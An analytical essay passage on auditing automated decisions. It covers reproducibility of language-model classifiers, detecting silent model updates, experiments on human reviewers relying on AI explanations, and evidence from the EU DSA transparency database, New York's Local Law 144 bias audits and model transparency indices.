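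The slowdown can be greater for a busy provider, because the slower method may apply to every request in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which the speed of a batch of eleven requests fell by 56% when one of them needed exact repetition. Xin and colleagues measured the exact modes of two widely used serving programs and found that each token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as usual with one and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long with the other.

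The slowdown may be shrinking. Xin and colleagues propose a method that keeps the faster operations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the ordinary software. Qi and colleagues keep the batch shape constant for the requests that need protection, and one version of their method added less than 1% to the time of a standard setup. Both results come from the methods' developers. The times are per generated token or per long reply, so the results may not carry over to a classifier that reads a long letter and returns one word.

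These methods guarantee the same output only on the same system. Qi and colleagues list the conditions, including the hardware, software versions, number format and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors could change the answers significantly. An office that wants to repeat a decision exactly two years later would have to record all of this and keep a machine that can still run the old software.

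### When the model has changed or disappeared

An office that rents its model faces a bigger obstacle, because the model may have changed by the time anyone asks. Providers usually offer version names that are each supposed to refer to one fixed model. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may change the software and hardware behind the name, or modify the model to block a new kind of misuse. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), many commercial providers don't fully document such updates.

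The customer can test from outside whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a statistical test that starts by assuming the model has the same weights as it did at an earlier date, then checks for outputs that would be unlikely if this were true. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

When the office starts using the system, it could send each of a few old letters to the model 20 times. Suppose the probability of "urgent" for one letter is always between 0.636 and 0.644. If the same letter gives values around 0.66 a month later, rounding is an unlikely explanation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that comparing probabilities in roughly this way can detect a single step of additional training. The paper also reports that existing methods were too expensive for most people, so hardly anyone outside the companies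 was checking for changes.

If the provider discloses only labels, the office needs to test letters near the boundary between two labels to detect a small change in the model, because such a change won't affect the label of an obvious letter. If the model's output is sampled randomly, a letter near the boundary might be labelled "urgent" in 50 of 100 runs at first and in 75 of 100 later. If the model hadn't changed, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

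The office could also use the log to rerun 1,000 recorded letters soon after first classifying them, to find out how many labels normally change. If the usual number is 15 and a later test gives 150, either the system has changed or the log is wrong. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) argues that rerunning a model is not a dependable way to audit what it did earlier, and that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time. This is right for a single letter, but repeat runs over many letters can reveal problems that nobody would find by reading the record.

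A positive result shows that something changed between two dates, but not what changed or whether it would have affected the woman's letter. Providers also routinely withdraw models as newer ones replace them, and the office can't test a model that has been withdrawn. The *Methodological Guide* suggests considering open models that an organisation runs on its own computers. Relins and Birks did this because the police data could not leave a secure system, but the model also stays available for as long as someone keeps the files. An office that prefers to rent a model could ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep the exact version running until the time for appeals has passed.

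### From the record to the reason

An auditor who only reads the log can reconstruct events without using the model. Ojewale and colleagues state that such a log provides no causal explanation, since it shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

She can also replay the decision. One way is to start from the stored reply and rerun the rest of the office's software, including the program that finds the label and the rule that assigns the letter to a pile. This too works without the model and should give the same result each time. It would expose a program that turned unreadable replies into "routine". *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) defends this kind of replay, arguing that an auditor needs to know how a result came to be accepted, which doesn't require the model to produce the same words again. *Reliable Before Profitable* similarly replayed its 44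 decisions from stored proposals.

In a different kind of replay, the auditor runs the letter through the model again, repeatedly, to measure how consistently it returns the same label. But even if all of 100 new runs returned "routine", they would not help her identify which part of the letter was responsible.

To find that out, she has to change the letter. Suppose the log contains the original probabilities, 0.62 for "urgent" and 0.31 for "routine". She first sends the unchanged letter 20 times and gets between 0.61 and 0.63 for "urgent", which suggests that the system still treats this letter as it did then. She then removes the sentence about the enclosed form, and the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.13. D rises from about 0.7 to 1.8, so the sentence had made "routine" considerably more likely. When she restores the sentence and changes the surname, the probabilities are the same as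 for the original letter. These results are evidence about what influenced the label, though the test has the same limits as the deletion tests in the last section.

If the unchanged letter had scored 0.85, she would have learned about a different system from the one that sorted the woman's letter. The test also needs the full text of the letter and the prompt, so a log that holds only digests would not be enough unless the office had kept the originals elsewhere.

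Auditors already test hiring software with altered inputs. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests a CV-screening system by changing the candidates' qualifications, the order in which they appear and the clues to their identity. It checks whether the decisions and stated assessments remain consistent with the CV, but makes no claim about whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. Tests that alter a letter call for the same caution about internal computation.

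If the software drew the label at random, the auditor can use the altered letters only to study the odds, and might find out why "routine" had one chance in three and not one in seven. The draw itself depended on a random number, so the office can explain why it went against the woman only if its software recorded that number.

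## Experiments with people who review or contest a decision

Somebody must read a log entry and object to it before it can lead to a correction. Suppose the benefits office asks a caseworker to review the model's labels before the letters go into the two piles. The caseworker sees "routine" on the woman's letter and can accept or change the label. Her choice depends on how far she trusts the model and what she can check in the time she has.

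### What a reviewer has to achieve

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting a wrong label or by overturning a right one. Let a be the share of the model's labels that are right, r the share of right labels she accepts, and w the share of wrong labels she accepts. With only two labels, overturning a wrong one always produces the right one, so the share of final decisions that are right is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

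Take 1,000 letters, 900 of them correctly labelled. A caseworker who accepts 80% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones ends up with 720 + 40 = 760 correct decisions. She has caught 40 errors and introduced 180, and the office would have had 900 correct decisions without her. (Her review could still be worth having if the 40 letters were about evictions and the 180 were routine ones that a colleague opened early.)

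Now the model adds a fluent reason to every label, and her acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong labels. She decides 810 + 30 = 840 cases correctly, so her accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, but she catches 30 errors instead of 40. In general, raising r and w by the same amount d changes her accuracy by (2a − 1) × d, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can therefore show an improvement even though the reviewer has become worse at catching mistakes.

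A reason the reviewer can check may work differently. If the screen shows her the sentence that the label supposedly rests on, she can compare it with the letter, and she should find problems more often when the label is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which proposes a measure of this property, cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone, because the explanations don't let people verify the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured how well explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, but an explanation can do that without helping a reviewer judge whether a particular label is right.

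### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did worse than the stronger of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat the stronger of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

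Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 420 papers, and the researchers checked a sample of just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

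They also found that people improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. But if the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will produce such a gain, including an explanation that is merely fluent. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and the studies with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

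### Reviewers who see biased recommendations

Employers often defend screening software by saying that a person makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this defence with 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, so they could set the amount and direction of racial bias.

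Without recommendations, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Under a milder bias, which the researchers based mostly on the behaviour of real models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendation rates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for these jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates.

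Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measured their unconscious associations between race and status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13% in this group. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% increase is only a lead for further research.

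The design gave participants little reason to resist the bias. The researchers had matched the qualified CVs for quality, so a participant could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate, and the pay did not depend on the choice. The participants were also not professional recruiters. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to obtain. Still, a small bias changes outcomes mainly in close cases, as with the CVs whose labels changed with the name. A caseworker who reviews letters one at a time has little chance of noticing that the surname affects the label in such cases. The surname test from section one would reveal it.

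Professionals with money at stake followed their system much less. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, using the sums for human resources staff and the loan for bankers.

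A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, not language models. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the group using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

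The professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two steps. They were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one, despite the warning. Most of them would have earned more by following either model every time, but on average neither group earned more than the people who worked alone.

The generic model nevertheless changed whom professionals chose. Working alone, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

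Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low figure as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say that professionals overrode the fair model to favour the candidates they preferred. The claim about favouring preferred candidates is doubtful, because the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or no model. Algorithm aversion is compatible with what happened to women and Italians. Someone can distrust a system and often overrule it, yet still lean slightly towards its advice in each choice. Over thousands of choices, that is enough to disadvantage a group.

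The 90% and the 55% measure different things, and the experiments differed in too many other ways to say what caused the gap. In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for better guidance on when to override the system. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An office that appoints a reviewer to catch discrimination would therefore have to tell her that this is her job and on what grounds she may overrule a label.

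### Reasons and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. Most people in a pilot study had got each question wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

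With a bare answer, participants agreed with Theta 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation raised these figures to 78.2% and 82.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7% because agreement increased more for right answers, but participants caught 17.2% of the wrong answers, down from 21.8%. When they rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale of 1 to 7, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones averaged 5.51.

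Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, so participants caught 31.8% of the wrong answers. They caught only 23.1% when an explanation accompanied the links. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model provides.

However, 189 of the 308 participants did not click on a single link. Those who clicked took about twice as long over a question and caught 37.0% of Theta's errors, compared with 24.2% when participants had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and caught more errors anyway.

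Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two thirds of the continent's people live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants needed only a rough division to notice this contradiction. They caught 30.3% of the errors when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent.

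*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the caseworker's. GPT-4o read descriptions of people and predicted either which of two income categories a person belonged to or whether a student would pass a course. It was right about 67% to 76% of the time. The researchers divided 320 participants into groups that saw the label alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive reason. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

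The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). Participants followed the label significantly more often with a neutral reason than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from participants following wrong labels. The most persuasive reasons did not increase agreement further, perhaps because participants found the exaggeration off-putting. These reasons also slowed decisions. The share of participants who were more accurate than the model was 30% with labels only, 31% with neutral reasons and 23% to 24% with persuasive reasons, though these differences could be due to chance.

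A reviewer who cannot check an answer might still benefit from hearing both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, four right and four wrong. Some saw an argument for the answer, and others saw arguments for and against it. The remaining groups saw the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or only the answer.

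According to the paper's summary, explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. But its measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the group with no explanation, at 47.3%. A more useful measure is the share of wrong answers that participants caught, which can be calculated from the accuracy figures. It was about 47% when they saw only the answer, 42% with the argument in its favour, and 53% with arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each group, the 11-point difference between the last two could easily be chance. Showing arguments on both sides would take the office little effort to try, since the model can write a case for "urgent" as readily as one for "routine".

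### When a reason helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for model-written reasons. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right. Participants who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its reasons scored 72.5%, better than the model's own 60%. The group given reasons written by human experts scored 55.5%, and the group given the model's probabilities for each option scored 47.0%.

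| Experiment and added material | Right answers accepted, without → with | Wrong answers corrected, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, explanation | 67% → 78% | 22% → 17% |
| Kim and colleagues, links | 67% → 73% | 22% → 32% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument in favour | 61% → 75% | 47% → 42% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments both ways | 61% → 68% | 47% → 53% |
| Cohen and colleagues, reasons on logic questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

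The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people had an accuracy of 37.0% when answering alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In another experiment, participants corrected 16.2% of a model's errors when they had its written reasons and 37.5% when they had probabilities. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the reasons and probabilities came from different models.

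The difficulty of checking an explanation may explain much of this. A logic question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, so a participant can test each step by reading a few lines. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. In the income task, participants could not confirm the label by reading, because a person's age and education do not determine what they earn, so a sensible reason can accompany a wrong label. This is an interpretation of results from different studies, and the logic test should be repeated because its groups of 20 were small.

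People's expertise and the difficulty of the task probably also affect how much an explanation helps. Wilson and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks. This makes sense if people check an explanation only when that is less work than solving the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues found that the model's reasoning or its summary seemed most helpful to people familiar with the kind of problem, while arguments on both sides helped most when people doubted they could solve it.

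*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open two passages of evidence beside the model's verdict. Seeing an explanation did not make participants rely more on wrong verdicts. Their comments suggest that they often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

"This letter concerns a form and is not time-sensitive" is a poor reason for the benefits office to show a caseworker. "Eviction date: none found" is better because she can check it against the letter, if the office gives her time to read all of it. One extra minute on each of 1,000 letters adds up to almost 17 hours.

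### Feedback and dividing the work

Experience with a classifier's errors may not be enough to teach a caseworker which labels to doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment on scientific reasoning questions in which participants got outside feedback on an assistant's answers. The assistant's record affected how persuasive it was, but after four wrong answers in a row it still persuaded people 61% of the time. Many who noticed that it was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

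The caseworker may get even less feedback than these participants. If she accepts the label "routine" for a letter about an eviction, a colleague may notice the mistake weeks later, or nobody may notice it. The office could mix letters whose correct labels are already known into her work and tell her afterwards which errors she missed. The office could also use her results to measure r and w.

Another option is to have the reviewer check fewer labels. Cohen and colleagues took the puzzle answers of the group that had seen probabilities and replaced a participant's answer with the model's wherever the model's two leading options were far enough apart. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the researchers applied this rule after the fact, and nobody worked under it. The result agrees with the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. Under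 such a rule, the reviewer would never see the model's confident errors, so the office would still need to draw a random sample of the confident labels for review.

### People on the receiving end

The woman who wrote the letter knows things the reviewer does not, most importantly that her landlord wants the flat back on Friday. To use that knowledge, she has to learn that a decision was made, understand what went wrong and be willing to object.

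*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) had job seekers test an AI recruitment system that explained its decisions. They rated it significantly fairer than their past experiences of recruitment and attributed this to its transparent and actionable feedback. Many worried more about bias in human recruiters than in AI. But the study compared the system with participants' memories of other employers and had no control group that received the same decisions without explanations, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference was due to the explanations.

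Feeling fairly treated could also make people less likely to object. One job seeker said they would not take an unfair response personally, knowing that it came from an AI. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants could write a follow-up question to Theta or say that they were satisfied. After a wrong answer, 65.3% wrote a question if the answer came without an explanation or link, compared with 27.6% if it came with an explanation. The drop was about as large after right answers. Asking a chatbot another question is very different from appealing a benefits decision, but if applicants react similarly, fluent explanations would reduce appeals from people with good grounds as well as from people without.

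None of these experiments gave people a decision about themselves and a real chance to appeal. They leave open whether an explanation, a human reviewer or a route of appeal makes people more willing to contest a decision, and whether it helps them succeed. To find out, an office could take some applications known to have been decided wrongly and others decided correctly, and randomly vary what the applicants receive. Some would get only the label, some a reason written by the model, and some the list of facts the model extracted. The office would count appeals and corrections separately for right and wrong decisions. It would have to correct the known mistakes promptly in every group, whether or not anyone appealed.

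There is some reason to expect the list of facts to do best, because the woman can easily check the blank entries that take a caseworker longest. She could see at a glance that "eviction date: none found" is wrong. This would help only if she received the list before Friday and somebody read her reply.

### Auditors with real logs

None of these experiments gave auditors real logs from a language model classifier and measured the errors they found. Ojewale and colleagues did not test their audit trail on auditors, and the auditor of the trading records was a language model. The benefits of logging described so far are therefore ones an auditor could obtain in principle.

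The office could measure how much the log helps auditors find faults. It would copy a month's log and plant known faults in it, such as a prompt that nobody had approved or an unreadable reply that the software had recorded as "routine". One group of auditors would get the letters, labels and log, and another would get only the letters and labels, with the same number of hours for each group. The office would have to count both the faults each group found and the sound entries it challenged by mistake, because auditors could find more faults simply by challenging more entries.

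## Observations of disclosure, documentation and audit rules in use

Some governments require organisations to publish records of automated decisions, or audits of the software that makes them. Researchers have studied what organisations did under these rules, though the rules were not designed as experiments.

A record helps someone like the woman only if the organisation publishes it, its contents are accurate, somebody outside the organisation uses it, and that use leads to a correction, a penalty or a change in the system. A rule can get records published without meeting any of the other conditions.

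### A public database of moderation decisions

When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account in the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also file a version without personal data in a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began filing in September 2023, and other platforms have had to file since February 2024.

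The platform fills in most of an entry by choosing from fixed lists. It selects the type of content, the restriction it imposed, a category such as scams and fraud, and the ground, which is either that the content was illegal or that it broke the platform's own terms. One field records whether software detected the content, and another whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. A compulsory free-text field holds the facts behind the decision. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, counted 33 fields in January 2024. Eight were always compulsory, eleven were compulsory only under certain conditions and eight were optional. The instructions left the status of the other six unclear.

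The automation fields do not record what kind of software a platform used. A list of banned words and a large language model both count as automated, so nobody can use the database to find out how many decisions language models made.

In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and listed 43% of decisions as fully automated. But a few marketplaces file most of the statements. Kieran Maynard's dashboard of the database, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, attributes hundreds of millions a month to Google Shopping alone, for products it removed from its listings. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how platforms moderate what people write.

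The violation platforms report most often is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a label that gives readers almost no information. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found similar habits in the 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. About 83% of YouTube's entries had a keyword to specify the violation, and the keyword was always "other". X, formerly Twitter, classed everything it moderated as illegal, whereas the other platforms nearly always cited their own terms. The format caused some of the vagueness because its list of content types had no option for accounts. A platform that suspended an account had to choose "other" and explain in free text.

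Fixed labels make decisions countable, but the counts can be compared between platforms only if the platforms would label the same case the same way. Here each platform labels its own decisions, and outsiders can't check the labels because the database leaves out the moderated content.

### Entries compared with the platforms' own reports

The platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals, which should describe the same activity as the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two. X filed 466,400 statements in the database over the 100 days and marked none as automated. In its own report, X listed 2.05 million actions in 54 days, and it reported that 36.5% of the actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts were automated. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automated, compared with 95% in the database, though the periods overlapped only partly.

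Meta described extensive full automation on Facebook and Instagram in its reports, but marked no entries as fully automated. The researchers suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check the software's accuracy. A benefits office could similarly count every letter as having had "human review" because a caseworker reads a sample each month.

The EU introduced common templates for the reports in July 2025, partly to make such comparisons easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of that year with the new reports. The table shows how often each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

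| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
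| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

YouTube's report contains well over a hundred times as many actions on user content as its database entries do. Snapchat's database entries include 1,755,538 actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, but its report includes only 2,961. YouTube's two counts for advertisements are almost the same, but its report attributes a much larger share of those actions to automation.

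When the two sources disagree, at least one is wrong or counts something different, but the comparison doesn't show which one. Agreement between them isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because the platform wrote both. A better test would compare the entries with the platform's internal data or with records that someone else keeps.

The law requires platforms to file without undue delay, but X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, yet dated nearly all its decisions to the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

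Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate, even if every count is correct. The new reports from the largest platforms are also supposed to include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that really broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged). YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. On the usual definitions, these figures would fit a system that examined 100,000 items and caught two of the roughly 1,080 that broke the rules. A system that flagged nothing would have had practically the same accuracy, so the accuracy figure alone would not alert a reader to the low recall. YouTube may have defined recall in some unusual way, since it reported 99.96% for advertisements.

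### Reasons in the free text

The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 gave no such explanation in any free text. Most of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule at all. In a better example, a platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use, and gave this as the reason for removing it. The sample was small, nearly all of it came from a single day, and only a language model and Brandes graded it, so the proportion may be quite different across the whole database.

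Individual entries in the sample still show that a compulsory field can be filled in without the required information. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts of the case. Another explained that its team did not know when the content had appeared, so it had copied in the date of the decision to upload the statement. Software that only checks whether a field is filled in would accept both entries.

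Brandes tested checks on three invented decision records by introducing 164 defects, one at a time. The standard format check caught all 51 cases in which a required section was missing and none of the other 113, which included blank answers and contradictions between fields. Stricter checks caught the rest, but none could detect a complete record that misreported a dissenting vote as agreement.

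Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues in which some of the 100 practitioners described coworkers who had falsified records. In one account, somebody changed the records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An append-only log with outside copies of its digests would expose such a change.

### Use of the database, and what follows from it

Besides the researchers who compared the database with the reports, other outsiders have used it. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million statements and concluded that, despite its shortcomings, the database gives researchers and civil society a new way to take part in regulation. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to connect the database's broad categories to the platforms' detailed terms, which might supply some of the missing precision. This can suggest which clause a platform probably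 applied, but not whether the post broke it, because outsiders cannot read the post. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) judged the database against its three legal purposes (transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring of illegal content) and found that it falls short.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

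The public database probably contributed little to these reversals. Users learn of a decision from the statement the platform sends them, which by law must explain how to appeal. The public version has no field for that explanation. Kaushal and colleagues noticed this in 2024, and Brandes confirmed it for the format in use since July 2025. The 30% is not an error rate, because users choose which decisions to appeal. They may appeal the worst decisions and accept the correct ones, or never find out that they could have won.

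The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and Trujillo and colleagues note that these covered content moderation, among other subjects. In their later comparison, which covers a period about two years afterwards, X's entries had many of the same faults.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law does not require records of individual decisions. It covers tools derived from machine learning or statistics, so it can apply to a language model that screens CVs, but the published audits concern hiring software in general.

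The auditor calculates what share of each group the tool selected, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. As AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains, the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination.

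This ratio does not show why the rates differ. The men who applied may have been better qualified, or the tool may have penalised women's names. The ratio can also miss the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found when they changed the names on otherwise identical CVs. If a tool selected 58% of one group and 50% of another purely because of their names, the ratio would be 0.86, and the audit would not flag the difference. A tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1, although its choices would be worthless.

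According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the employer discloses this.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

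An employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law, or it may have no tool that the law covers. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. Many employers also lack the data on applicants' race and gender needed to calculate the ratio. The published audits may give too favourable a picture, because an employer whose tool does badly has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

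The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, and that the department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

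The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department found violations especially hard to identify when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. This seriously weakens a system that relies on complaints, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her cannot complain about it. The employers who disclose least are therefore the least likely to be investigated.

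Even when employers comply, the notices and audits may not help applicants much. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on its study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. An applicant who did find an audit would learn the tool's selection rates for whole groups, but not why it rejected her.

The law had one effect even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had begun to avoid the tools altogether. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. If recruiters went back to reading CVs themselves, their choices may have been more or less fair than the software's, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to audit those choices.

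Changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit using it in ways that discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A rejected applicant could invoke the prohibition even if the employer had published nothing.

### Model cards and system cards

Most documentation of language models comes from their developers. A model card typically describes what a model is for, what data its developer trained it on, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. A system card covers the wider product, including its filters, its safety tests and the risks that remain. Both describe a model or product in general and do not record individual decisions.

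The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score was 37 for ten developers in October 2023 and rose to 58 in the next edition, which drew on reports from 14 developers. The average fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

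The averages also depend on which companies the researchers score and what they ask, so the fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive. For the same reason, the rise to 58 was weak evidence for the 2024 edition's suggestion that the index drives improvement. The 2025 edition proposes a smaller effect, in which major companies try to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank high.

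The 2025 edition found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks, but disclose less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They also say little about overlap between the training data and the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it memorized the answers, so a customer can't tell from the score how well it will handle new material.

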